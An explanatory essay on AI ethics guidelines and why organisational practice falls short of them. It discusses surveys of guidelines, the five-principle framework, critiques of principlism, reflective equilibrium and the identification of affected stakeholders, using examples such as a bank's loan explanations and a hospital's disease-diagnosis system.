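# How AI ethics guidelines can rest on moral principles, and why practice falls short of them

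## What AI ethics guidelines say and what the gap is

An AI ethics guideline is a published document in which an organisation states the principles it will follow when it builds or uses artificial intelligence. Companies, governments, professional associations and charities all issue them. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 guidelines, nearly two thirds of them from 2017 to 2019. Guidelines are one part of responsible AI, which is practitioners' term for the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to try to build and use AI ethically. What an organisation does often differs from what its guideline states, and this difference is called the principle-practice gap.

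Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to decide who gets a loan, and its guideline contains the words "we value transparency". These words rest on a moral principle, a general statement of what the bank owes to people. Here the principle is that anyone whose life a decision changes should be able to understand it and respond to it. A rule specifies what staff must do to follow the principle. For example, whenever the bank refuses an applicant, a named member of staff must write to the applicant within ten days and give the main reasons. A checklist is a fixed list of items that staff confirm before work proceeds. The bank's checklist reduces the same idea to the line "Explanation provided: yes / no".

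A rule adds detail to a principle by specifying who must do what and when, but a form for recording compliance omits most of that detail. A clerk can truthfully tick "yes" on the form after sending a letter that reads "your application did not meet our criteria". Filling in the form after the refusal has gone out is box-ticking, which means completing a required procedure in a way that cannot change the decision it is meant to inform.

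### What the documents share

In the best-known count of AI ethics guidelines, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country was represented independently of international organizations. The researchers sorted the documents' recurring ideas under eleven headings.

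| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ideas under the heading |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | absence of bias, equality, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, peace, the common good |
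| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, but five appear in more than half, which Jobin and colleagues describe as an emerging convergence. These principles are broad categories, though. A document was counted under "justice and fairness" if it called for unbiased data, accessible products, or a right to challenge decisions, and a company could provide any one of these without the other two.

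Jobin and colleagues found plenty of disagreement about what the same principles meant. On transparency, issuers variously wanted organisations to disclose source code, the limits of the system, who is responsible for it, or how much money was invested in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while most proposals for technical solutions came from the private sector. On fairness, companies wrote much less about discrimination than about bias. Few documents defined responsibility, and those that assigned it variously named developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. These differences matter a great deal to the refused loan applicant, because publishing the model's source code and writing a letter with reasons both count as transparency, but only the letter is likely to help.

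Some of the demands also conflict. Larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but gathering them is hard to reconcile with giving people control over their own data, and the documents did not make clear which principle should take priority.

The later and larger count by Corrêa and colleagues produced much the same leading principles, with reliability and safety added, and again the same principle had different meanings in different documents. The Internet Society defined fairness as AI offering social and economic opportunities to all, while New Zealand's AI Forum defined it as AI systems doing no unjust harm. A system could easily meet the second definition and fail the first. Corrêa and colleagues also found that 98% of the documents relied on guidance with no legal force, and only 2% offered practical tools for carrying out the principles. The number of shared principles also varies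 between reviews, from three to ten in a table in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025).

### From long lists to five principles

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) saw the growing number of principles as a problem because organisations might choose whichever ones suited them. They drew 47 principles from six prominent documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration and a report by a UK House of Lords committee. They then compared these with the four principles commonly used in medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy (people's power to decide for themselves) and justice.

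Most of the 47 principles fitted under the medical ones. Privacy went under non-maleficence because losing it harms people, and sustainability and dignity went under beneficence. The medical principles did not cover a demand that appeared in all six documents under various names, that people should be able to understand AI systems and hold someone to account for them. Floridi and Cowls made this a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works).

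They added explicability because a small number of people build systems that alter the lives of nearly everyone else. Without some understanding of those systems, other people cannot tell whether a system does them good or harm, decide sensibly what to delegate to it, or find the person at fault when it goes wrong. Explicability therefore matters mainly because it protects the other four principles, which makes it an instrumental principle rather than a core one such as autonomy.

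The scheme is tidy partly because each of its five principles covers a lot. Jobin and colleagues counted privacy, dignity and sustainability separately, and neither way of sorting is wrong. Floridi and Cowls warn that the six documents use similar terms for different things, and that all six came from Western liberal democracies or from initiatives with global scope. The later spread of the five principles is not good evidence that groups reached the same view independently, because the European Commission's expert group on AI largely adopted them for its 2019 guidelines, which in turn influenced the OECD's. Floridi was a member of that expert group and disclosed funding from Facebook and Google.

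### Why medicine is a doubtful model

AI guidelines gained some credibility from their resemblance to medical ethics. Medicine uses principlism, a method of reasoning from several principles with no fixed ranking. Philosophers dispute whether the method is coherent, but it has shaped medical training and policy for decades. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that four other features of medicine make its principles effective, and that AI development lacks all four.

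Medicine has a common aim that AI development lacks. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and the law backs this with fiduciary duties, which are obligations to put the client's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. The people a credit model scores, for example, are often not the developer's customers, and the developer's company owes its fiduciary duty to shareholders. Ethical decisions then become a contest between interests. Mittelstadt acknowledges that medicine also faces financial pressures, since hospitals have budgets and many new therapies come from private firms, but he argues that strict regulation of medical institutions keeps these pressures from overriding the patient's welfare.

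Medicine also has a long history of doing wrong and recording what it learned. The American Medical Association's code of 1847 took a paternalistic view of the doctor's duty to do good, and respect for the patient's autonomy came much later. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such history, and they may never learn how their choices affected people. When a guideline commits them to "fairness", they have no shared past cases to help them decide which of several competing meanings applies.

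Medicine also has established ways to turn principles into decisions, including ethics committees, hospital policies, licensing schemes and precedents from similar cases. Clinicians seldom need to cite beneficence by name, because the policies they follow already take account of it. AI developers had methods for bringing values into design, but researchers had studied these mostly in universities, where the commercial pressure is lower. Mittelstadt adds that agreeing on a principle does not mean agreeing on the rules derived from it. This is probably his strongest point, since it holds whatever the history of the profession. People may all accept that the bank should be transparent without accepting ten days, or the main reasons instead of all of them, so each of those choices needs its own justification.

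The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose their licence, and an injured patient can sue. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the two largest professional bodies in computing, can expel a member, but that person may go on working as before. On this view, a company that signs a guideline without enforceable obligations gives up nothing and may still gain a reputation for trustworthiness.

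### What has changed since 2019

Accountability has probably advanced the most. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) contrasts voluntary principles with the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law and sets obligations by level of risk. The Act closes only part of the gap. Mittelstadt's test was whether regulation would establish clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes, and a duty to meet the requirements for a class of risk is weaker than a duty to put somebody's interests first.

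The change in methods is harder to judge, because the problem was more in choosing among tools than in a shortage of them. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, cite a 2019 review that already listed 106 tools and methodologies. They complained that practitioners could not sort through so many, and that too few tests showed which ones work and where.

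A newer method has the same weakness. Developers now write configuration files that instruct AI coding agents, programs that write and change software for them, and some of those instructions match ethical principles. Gao and colleagues examined 40,079 of these files and found at least one matching statement in 39.4% of them, though they counted anything whose content fitted a principle, including what may simply be good engineering. Developers are therefore turning principles into concrete rules on a large scale, but parts of those principles are missing from the rules. None of the 93 files analysed for fairness dealt with unfair discrimination or bias; the instructions concerned matters such as translating text and making software accessible to disabled users. Almost all the transparency instructions were about reporting to developers and maintainers, with little for the people who use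 the finished product. Whether the agents follow any of these instructions remains untested.

Common aims and professional history show less sign of change. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which profit and deadlines discourage staff from ethical work. It also notes that many practitioners now have formal responsibility for this work, which may be the start of a professional culture.

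### Whether reading a code changes a decision

Mittelstadt argues that codes achieve little without enforcement, and cites an experiment with the ACM's code of ethics. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) describes the experiment, which recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and then answered 11 vignettes, short descriptions of a dilemma with two possible actions and an "unsure" option. The researchers adapted most of the vignettes from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum. In one, participants chose between downloading data to a personal hard drive to work at home and staying late at the office.

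The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group (29 students and 49 professionals) read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The other group (34 students and 56 professionals) read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any vignette, among either students or professionals. The researchers repeated the test without two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent thirty seconds on the background page, and still found no significant difference.

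Mittelstadt reports this result as showing that the code has little effect on day-to-day decisions, but the experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do, and choosing between two fixed actions is not much like making decisions at work. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no ethical prompt at all. Some vignettes left almost no room for improvement, such as the hard-drive case, where 32 of the 34 students who had not seen the code chose to stay late.

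The groups were also small. On a vignette about collecting user data, 52% of students who saw the code chose the second option, compared with 35% of those who did not. Among professionals, the figures were 59% and 46%. Singling out one of eleven vignettes after seeing the results does not prove that the code had an effect, but a study with groups this small could easily miss a real effect of that size.

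No one in the experiment enforced the code either, and research on business codes suggests that enforcement matters a lot. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a dissertation that pools earlier studies, finds that codes, enforcement and support from top managers all improve ethical decisions and behaviour. Mittelstadt cites a different meta-analysis, in which the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect. In *Toward Effective Codes* (2011), a statistical model that included a code's content, how it was communicated and whether managers backed it explained 32% of the unethical behaviour observed. The evidence is therefore mixed for codes alone and more favourable for codes that managers enforce, although *Good apples in good barrels* cautions that the finding on enforcement rests on a limited number of studies.

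McNamara and colleagues did find an unplanned difference between students who mentioned the Volkswagen emissions scandal and those who did not. One vignette resembled the scandal, in which software made cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned it would have written the cheating software, while the other students were significantly more willing to. This is at most weak evidence that knowing about the scandal affected their answers, because students who follow the news may differ in other ways. It fits with a later experiment by Nahar and colleagues on 29 practitioners, in which vivid stories of harm led people to spend longer looking for harms in their own work.

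### Three gaps under one name

People use "the gap between principles and practice" for three separate failures. The first is that a principle may be too vague to follow. In an example from Schiff and colleagues, the Finnish company Tieto declared itself "committed to harness AI for good". A bank that says only that it values transparency has the same problem. Nobody can show that it broke its commitment, because the commitment doesn't rule out any particular conduct.

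An organisation may also act against a clear principle it has adopted, as the bank would if it adopted the ten-day rule and then sent no letters. Schiff and colleagues point to breaches of law and public trust that came to light while companies were publishing principles. They do not attribute these to bad faith alone. A company contains groups with competing aims, and those who care about a principle may have little influence over the product.

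Staff may also follow the principle in form only. Nahar and colleagues describe a team that filled in its responsible-AI templates after the fact, solely to show clients that it had complied. At the bank, every file would have a ticked box, but every refused applicant would still get a letter without reasons. To outsiders, the bank would appear to be following the principle. Critics call it ethics washing when an organisation uses such paperwork to win trust or avoid regulation without changing its conduct.

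A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. Vague guidelines need specific requirements, such as the ten-day rule. More detail doesn't help when a bank ignores the rule it already has; somebody needs the authority to enforce that rule, or the bank has to face a penalty for breaking it. Where staff already treat the form as paperwork, further rules mostly add more boxes to fill in. An auditor would do better to ask whether anything written on the form has ever changed a refusal.

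## Choosing a moral basis that holds together

Most AI guidelines list several principles but give staff no way to choose between them when they conflict. A bank that promises both accuracy and explainability, for instance, may find that nobody can explain its most accurate credit model. It then needs a reason to prefer one promise to the other. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a list of principles can provide such reasons, mostly in medical ethics, from which AI guidelines took much of their vocabulary.

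### Core and instrumental principles

Some of these conflicts are less fundamental than they look. The philosopher Cansu Canca argues in Communications of the ACM's *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles* that guidelines mix core principles, which matter in themselves, with instrumental ones, which matter because they protect the core principles. Her core principles are respect for autonomy, beneficence (which for her includes avoiding harm) and justice. Transparency is instrumental. If a bank's credit model is transparent, applicants can understand and challenge the bank's decisions, which protects their autonomy and helps to expose unfair treatment. Accountability is also instrumental, since it serves justice by assigning responsibility and reduces harm through deterrence.

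Canca's group, the AI Ethics Lab, sorted the AI principles published up to October 2020 under the three core headings. About 25–30% concerned autonomy, 32–36% harm and benefit, and 36–42% justice. She takes this to mean that organisations give the three similar weight, but a count of statements can't show that, because a company may mention justice often and still sacrifice it whenever it becomes expensive. Justice is also a much more general heading than the other two, as she points out, which raises its share.

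The division is useful because instrumental principles are interchangeable. Canca considers explainability crucial for software that estimates risk to help judges set bail and parole, since the judge and the defendant both need to engage with the estimate and check its fairness. She doesn't consider it necessary for a system that optimises a car's energy use. Drivers need to know what the system does and whether it is safe, and developers can establish its accuracy and safety by rigorous testing. If making the system explainable would make it less accurate or less safe, the manufacturer should not prioritise explainability. The choice is not a deep dilemma, because the manufacturer is only choosing the better of two ways to protect drivers.

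But a substitute has to protect the same people in the same respect. Suppose a court bought a bail tool that had excellent test results but that nobody could explain. Testing could show that the tool treats groups of defendants fairly on average, but it wouldn't enable an individual defendant to discover that her score is based on someone else's conviction. Anyone who wants to drop an instrumental principle therefore needs to name the core value it protected and show that something else now protects that value.

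Privacy is harder to classify. Canca treats it as instrumental, along with consent. But a hospital clerk might read a stranger's medical record out of curiosity, tell nobody and soon forget it. The patient never finds out, suffers no harm and makes every later decision as she would have anyway. Most people would still say that the clerk wronged her. Floridi and Cowls, who put privacy under the avoidance of harm, would have trouble explaining why. Canca could explain it better by saying that respecting autonomy includes respecting a person's authority over who knows what about her. But that would make privacy part of autonomy rather than a means to it, so it couldn't be replaced as a means can. For example, the hospital could not make up for the clerk's reading by encrypting its records more strongly.

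Other privacy rules are means to an end. A company might delete precise location data to stop stalkers from finding its users, and a different safeguard might work equally well. It is probably better to classify each privacy requirement separately than to give "privacy" a single classification.

### When core principles conflict

Canca's group also made a simplified checklist, The Box, to help developers find substitutes for instrumental principles and notice when a conflict is between core ones. Her example of a core conflict is a system for diagnosing a dangerous and highly contagious disease. To build an accurate system quickly, scientists need large amounts of personal data that they cannot completely anonymise. Asking for proper consent would delay the project while more people caught the disease, but going ahead without it would violate the patients' autonomy. Better security might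 make a leak less likely, but it can't replace the patients' consent.

She concludes that principles alone cannot settle such a case and that the organisation should bring in ethics experts, who can apply full moral theories. This leaves the problem largely unsolved, because one expert may be a utilitarian and another a Kantian, and the organisation would still have to decide whose theory to follow.

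### Clouser and Gert's objection

In 1990 the philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert published "A Critique of Principlism", the article that gave principlism its name. They argued against the approach of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) set out the four principles that Floridi and Cowls later adapted for AI. *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics* (Annoni, 2026) reconstructs the criticism, mainly from the fuller version that Gert, Clouser and Charles Culver published in 2006.

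Mill's principle of utility is shorthand for utilitarianism, so someone who doesn't know how to apply it can go back to the theory and ask what counts as a benefit and whose benefit counts. The critics argue that Beauchamp and Childress's principles have no single theory behind them. Each takes up the main concern of a different thinker: autonomy from Kant, consequences from Mill, justice from Rawls and the avoidance of harm from Gert himself. Without those theories, the critics say, the principles are only chapter headings for groups of concerns.

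A principle that serves only as a heading gives people no way to work out what to do. The principle of justice, for example, calls for fair distribution but includes no account of which distributions are fair, and Gert and his co-authors describe it as "functioning simply as a checklist of moral concerns". The principles also have no systematic relation to each other, so they often conflict, and there is no shared theory for resolving the conflicts. People can then pick whichever principle they prefer in each case. The critics call this the "anthology syndrome", after the textbooks that present students with a selection of incompatible theories.

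The 2006 version adds that the principles do not distinguish moral rules from moral ideals. A rule such as "do not deceive" forbids causing harm. Everyone can obey it towards everyone else all the time, and a person who breaks it without an adequate reason is liable to punishment. Nobody can fully achieve an ideal such as relieving suffering, so people have to choose whom to help and deserve no punishment for the help they don't give. "Respect for autonomy" covers both the rule against deceiving patients and the ideal of helping them to decide well. AI guidelines often have the same fault. When a company lists "benefit humanity" beside "do not deceive users", a manager can treat the two as comparable goods and accept some deception for the sake of some benefit.

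The critics object that the principles "provide a guide only when no guide is needed". In the contagious disease case, they argue, the scientists already knew to care about consent and infections, so citing autonomy for the first and beneficence for the second only repeats what they knew.

### Beauchamp and Childress's reply

Beauchamp and Childress concede that they have no general moral theory, which they say they never claimed to have, and that their principles only classify moral norms until someone interprets them and adds detail. But they deny that the classification starts out empty, because they draw it from what they call the common morality. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), Beauchamp defines this as the morality that all reasonable people share, which rests on social convention and tradition. He argues that people agree about it far more than about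 any philosophical theory.

Some evidence supports this. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin served on the American commission that wrote the Belmont Report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, he found that its members agreed fairly easily even on difficult cases but disagreed thoroughly about moral theory. Beauchamp and Childress are another example, since one describes himself as a rule-utilitarian and the other as a Christian deontologist, someone who bases ethics on duties.

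It is less clear how much the common morality contains. *Forty Years of the Four Principles* (Shea, 2020) summarises an essay by Griffin Trotter, who accepts that a common morality exists but thinks it is small and general. Trotter argues that many of the norms in the textbook are modern, liberal ones that are popular among Western intellectuals. *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* (Childress and Beauchamp, 2021) defends the common morality against critics who deny that it exists. That defence would not answer Trotter, who disputes what follows from the existence of a common morality. His doubt applies more strongly to AI guidelines, because Jobin and colleagues found few of them outside rich countries.

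The detail comes from specification, the step that turned "we value transparency" into the bank's ten-day rule. Gert and his co-authors reply that two people can specify the same principle in opposite ways and each claim to have done it properly. A hospital might specify autonomy as "patients must agree to each use of their records" or as "patients must be able to object". Beauchamp and Childress expect repeated discussion of similar cases to bring such versions together. Annoni answers that a profession can converge on a view because it suits the profession.

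For conflicts, Beauchamp and Childress rely mainly on balancing, or judging which principle weighs more in the circumstances. A principle in their scheme is a firm obligation that gives way only to another obligation. Beauchamp compares this to law, where judges also have to exercise judgement when legal principles conflict. To answer the charge that balancing is mere intuition, the 1994 edition of the textbook set conditions for overriding a principle:

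- There are better reasons to act on the overriding principle than on the one it overrides.
- The action has a realistic prospect of achieving its aim.
- No morally preferable alternative exists.
- The action infringes the principle as little as possible.
- The person acting tries to minimise the bad effects of the infringement.

Tomlinson, in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, argues that these conditions never compare the weight of two principles. The first assumes that somebody has already made the comparison. The others help people find the option that infringes least, whichever principle matters more. For example, Beauchamp and Childress opposed compulsory HIV tests before marriage because such tests found few cases that voluntary testing would miss, and because counselling protected spouses better. These are good reasons, but they remove the conflict rather than weighing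 the principles. Where a conflict was real, as with a patient who might infect his partners but did not want to hear that he had HIV, they declared disclosure justified "in light of the possible consequences" and gave no further argument.

*Challenging Operations*, an article on decisions in humanitarian aid, records that by 2009 the list included a requirement to treat all affected parties impartially. Annoni objects that Beauchamp and Childress never define impartiality and could hardly do so without adopting at least a minimal moral theory, which they have declined to do. Shea's own, similar criticism is that people can't decide whether a benefit outweighs a harm without some view of what is good for human beings, which the four principles don't include.

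The reply therefore answers the charge of emptiness but doesn't justify the final weighing. This matters less often than the critics imply, because many conflicts disappear when people look hard for alternatives. *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* quotes a case from tuberculosis control in which, other things being equal, paying patients to complete their treatment takes priority over detaining them. The scientists in Canca's example could look for alternatives too. Enough patients might consent to the use of their records for training a first version, or the hospital might be able to train the system on its own computers so that no records leave the building. If neither option works, the conflict remains, and principlism provides no argument for either side.

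Gert's theory cannot always settle such conflicts either. He and his co-authors hold that informed, impartial and rational people will sometimes have disagreements that cannot be resolved, and that any theory that denies this is false. So unresolved conflicts alone don't count against principlism. A better objection is that principlism has no test for telling an honest disagreement from a self-serving one.

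### What other bases would decide

A single moral theory should offer consistency and a standard for weighing competing considerations. Each of the main candidates gives the scientists a different way to think about the missing consent.

A utilitarian would compare the total effects on everyone's welfare. If early diagnosis would prevent many infections and the data would probably stay secure, the scientists should go ahead. Consent is only instrumental on this view, so Canca's clash between two core principles becomes a factual question about harms and benefits. The answer could easily change if, for example, patients learned about the project and started to avoid testing, because the disease might then spread faster. Utilitarians also disagree about what to assess. Some would judge this one project, while rule-utilitarians would judge a general rule that lets researchers use medical records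 during epidemics, including its effect on trust in hospitals.

A Kantian would mainly ask whether the scientists treat the patients merely as a means to other people's health. Using identifiable records without asking the patients seems to do that, however many lives are at stake. A Kantian might still accept the use of records under a public law that all citizens, including the patients, could rationally endorse. The project would then be permissible because the patients could endorse the law, so a private company could not justify the same use by forecasting large benefits.

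Unlike Beauchamp and Childress's account of common morality, Gert's is a worked-out system, with ten general rules, a set of ideals and a two-step procedure for hard cases. The scientists would first describe the case using only morally relevant facts that any moral agent could understand. Then they would ask what would happen if everybody knew that people in those circumstances were allowed to act this way. The act is strongly justified if all impartial, rational people would favour allowing it, and unjustified if none would. If such people would disagree, the act is controversial, and a person who does it may still be liable to punishment.

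The disease system probably falls into the controversial group. Some people would accept losing control over their records in exchange for faster diagnosis, and others would fear that sick people would hide their symptoms. The scientists would have to justify the system, because using records that patients gave in confidence breaks a promise, while preventing infections is only an ideal for anyone who has no special duty to do it. Gert's procedure also rules out arguments that depend on secrecy, such as "this will be fine as long as nobody finds out."

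Human rights are a different kind of basis. Governments have agreed to them in treaties, and people can support them for religious, Kantian or utilitarian reasons. The scientists' project still involves a conflict between the right to privacy and the right to health, which includes the control of epidemics, but human rights law has a settled way of handling it. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a public authority may interfere with private life only if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary for an aim such as protecting health. Courts then ask whether the interference was proportionate. The scientists could proceed if a law authorised the use of records, with safeguards, and no less intrusive method would work.

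Proportionality still involves balancing, so Tomlinson's question about weight still applies. The advantage is that a legislature sets the terms in public and a court can check them, whereas a company that balances principles for itself judges its own case. Human rights have limits as a basis for company guidelines, though. The treaties bind states, and the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out companies' responsibility to respect these rights, are not binding law. Rights also set a minimum, so they are less helpful for questions that go beyond it, such as whether a company should build a more useful product for poorer customers.

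None of these bases would justify the project if willing volunteers could supply the data, and the harm of a leak matters under all of them. They differ on which new facts should change the decision. Strong evidence that the system would save twice as many lives should make a utilitarian much more supportive of the project. A court would weigh that evidence as one factor in judging proportionality, and a Kantian could consider it irrelevant.

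Some frameworks try to avoid the choice by using several theories together. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, calls consequentialist, deontological and virtue ethics complementary. He considers duties most relevant when developers collect data and align models, and outcomes a natural concern after deployment. A team that applied this division literally to the disease system would consider consent during data collection, but the benefits only once doctors used the system. Duties would stop the project before anybody had weighed the lives it might save, simply because data collection comes first. This is a version of the anthology syndrome. Catapang does not claim to offer a new moral theory, and his proposal for engineering checks at each stage doesn't depend on dividing the theories this way.

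Adopting one theory has its own problems. Utilitarians and Kantians have never settled their dispute, so anyone who picks a side will struggle to defend the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises a democratic objection. An ethicist who advises a public body may prefer Kant, but it is hard to see why the public should be subject to that preference, especially if only people trained in philosophy can follow the reasoning.

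### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is the usual proposal for making a set of several moral principles coherent without a master theory. The philosopher John Rawls described the method in 1971, and it now dominates moral and political philosophy. People who use it adjust their principles and their judgements about cases in light of each other until the two are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sets out the steps.

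The method starts from considered judgements, which are moral convictions that people form when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also excluded judgements in which people have little confidence. Joseph Raz objected that a hesitant judgement might be right, and that people should use the method itself to decide which judgements to keep.

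Suppose the scientists' hospital forms a group to think about the disease system, and its members are confident of three things. A doctor may report a dangerous infection to the health authorities without the patient's permission. Researchers must not test a drug on patients who don't know about it. A hospital must not sell its records to advertisers, even to pay for a new clinic. The group looks for a principle that explains these judgements and also applies to the disease system.

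The group first tries the principle "nobody may use information about a patient without consent". This explains why selling records is wrong, but it would also forbid doctors from reporting infections. The group has to change either the principle or its judgement about reporting, so it tries an exception for uses that are necessary to prevent serious harm to others and that burden the patient little. The new principle fits all three judgements and seems to permit the disease system. But it would also let the developer keep the records for every later product with some health benefit, which hardly anyone in the group can accept. So the group adds that the developer may use the records only for this disease and must then delete them.

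If the group stopped here, it would have a narrow reflective equilibrium, which makes the judgements people already hold more consistent. To reach a wide one, the members would also have to consider rival principles, the best arguments for and against each, and relevant theories and facts from outside ethics. They might study whether reporting rules discourage people from seeking tests, and some might then lose confidence in their original judgement about reporting. Every judgement remains open to revision. Nobody can examine every principle and argument, as Rawls admitted, so in practice people compare a few serious rivals.

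On the most common interpretation, a principle is justified by fitting into this whole body of judgements and theories, and it doesn't need to follow from an unquestionable starting point. This risks circularity. If the group adopts a theory of privacy only because it lets the project proceed, the theory adds no support for proceeding. Norman Daniels, who developed the method after Rawls, therefore required background theories to be supported partly by judgements other than those the principles already rest on.

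Beauchamp and Childress also use reflective equilibrium, but in a slightly different form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics* points out that they treat the common morality as a foundation, whereas Rawls treated even firm convictions as provisional. Their version is more stable, but Trotter's doubt about whether everyone really shares that foundation applies to it too.

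Critics of the method say that coherent beliefs may still be false or cruel. Someone who starts with monstrous convictions and holds them firmly enough could end with a coherent set of monstrous principles. Defenders answer that a scientist with fixed and absurd beliefs can also follow scientific procedure to an absurd result. Different people may also reach different equilibria. T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's main defenders, replies that using the method carefully doesn't by itself prove that a person's conclusions are justified. When two people disagree, they should trace where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better choice there. If neither can find a fault, both views may be equally justified. Other critics complain that the method is empty because it absorbs every argument against it. Scanlon largely accepts this, but he notes that the method still rules out treating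 any class of judgements as beyond challenge from the start.

The evidence on bias is more worrying in practice. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' moral judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. A company's ethics group is unlikely to do better, but it could at least show members the cases in different orders and collect their answers separately before any discussion.

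Companies also have difficulty meeting Rawls's conditions, because a considered judgement should come from someone with nothing to gain or lose, and a product's developers usually have a good deal to gain. Annoni similarly criticises medicine, where professional bodies interpret the principles with little input from patients and may simply pool the views of insiders. To involve a wider range of people, the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory of disadvantage in response. In a more modest version, researchers ask the public only for judgements about particular cases and develop the theory themselves, since few people have a worked-out moral theory. The hospital's group could use either approach with patients.

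### What a morally divided organisation can adopt

An organisation's staff and customers will not agree on a moral theory, and the organisation doesn't need them to. In his later work, Rawls looked for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different moral and religious doctrines accept the same political principles for different reasons. An organisation can aim for something similar on a smaller scale. A utilitarian employee may support a strict consent rule because it keeps patients' trust, while a Kantian colleague supports it because patients should not be used merely as a means to an end. Both can follow the rule and help enforce it.

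The consensus has to extend beyond general wording. Gert, Clouser and Culver suggest that the Belmont commission agreed on its principles partly because they were so general, and that it would never have agreed on a more detailed account. Almost anyone can endorse "fairness" in the abstract. But in Toulmin's experience the commission's members also agreed on particular cases, so a company should look for agreement there. It could ask staff and people affected by its systems to judge a dozen difficult cases, then publish those on which most of them agree, with the reasons each side gives. Developers would then have some of the shared precedents that Mittelstadt found missing from their field.

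A company can defend the three or four core principles as a list of what nobody may overlook, as long as it doesn't present them as a method for reaching answers. It should state which core value each instrumental principle protects, so that staff can tell when a substitute is good enough. It should also list prohibitions such as "do not deceive users" separately from aspirations such as "benefit society", which answers Gert's complaint about rules and ideals without requiring his whole theory. Human rights can serve as a minimum that managers may not trade away for commercial benefits.

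Canca thinks an organisation's own principles are most useful when even a full analysis leaves several options equally permissible. A company can declare in advance whether it prioritises individual autonomy or reducing harm, and then decide hard cases consistently. That is fair to staff, who know what they are joining, and to customers who can go elsewhere. It is harder to justify to the patients whose records train the disease system, because they never chose the company or its priorities. Contractualists, who ask whether anyone affected could reasonably reject a principle, would want to hear the patients' objections first.

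For that system, a hospital with divided staff could reasonably commit to seeking volunteers first. If too few came forward, it would use other patients' records only under a public law, with open notice and a fixed date for deletion. Most utilitarians could accept these limits to maintain trust, and human rights lawyers would recognise the conditions. Some Kantians would still object to any use without each patient's consent. The hospital should record their objection and admit that it chose this policy, since its principles alone did not determine it.

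## Deciding who is affected and what respect for them requires

Patients whose records train a medical AI system are easy to overlook because they neither buy nor use it. They are still affected stakeholders, meaning people who gain, lose or bear risk from a system. An organisation has to identify these people before it can ask whether they have good grounds to object. It then has to decide how to weigh one person's objection against another's convenience.

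### Listing the people a system affects

Suppose a benefits office buys a tool that fills in most of the yearly renewal form from other public records. This saves 100,000 claimants ten minutes each, or about 16,667 hours altogether. The tool also suspends payments when the records seem to show income that a claimant hasn't declared. Each year it wrongly suspends the benefits of 20 claimants, for example because it confuses two people with the same name.

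The office can list the people affected by following the tool from its data to its after-effects. The tool learned from old case files, so the list starts with the people in those files, many of whom no longer claim anything. It also includes the data workers who labelled the files as honest or fraudulent, perhaps for a contractor that paid them by the file. Caseworkers have to handle the suspensions and phone calls. Most claimants save time, but 20 lose their income for some weeks, and their children and landlords may suffer too. The tool also harms people it never assesses, such as a family entitled to benefits who don't apply because they fear a false accusation.

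Most organisations work with a much shorter list. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reports a survey of 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one particular system each had worked on. While 32% said their system affected people who didn't use it, only 11% had involved such people in its development. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. So at least 65% of the practitioners who knew they were affecting non-users left them out, and at least 85% of those who knew they were affecting the public left the public out. Practitioners most often involved typical end users (58%) and experts in the field (23%). The participants were mostly men in the UK. The recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who already cared about it, and practice elsewhere may well be worse.

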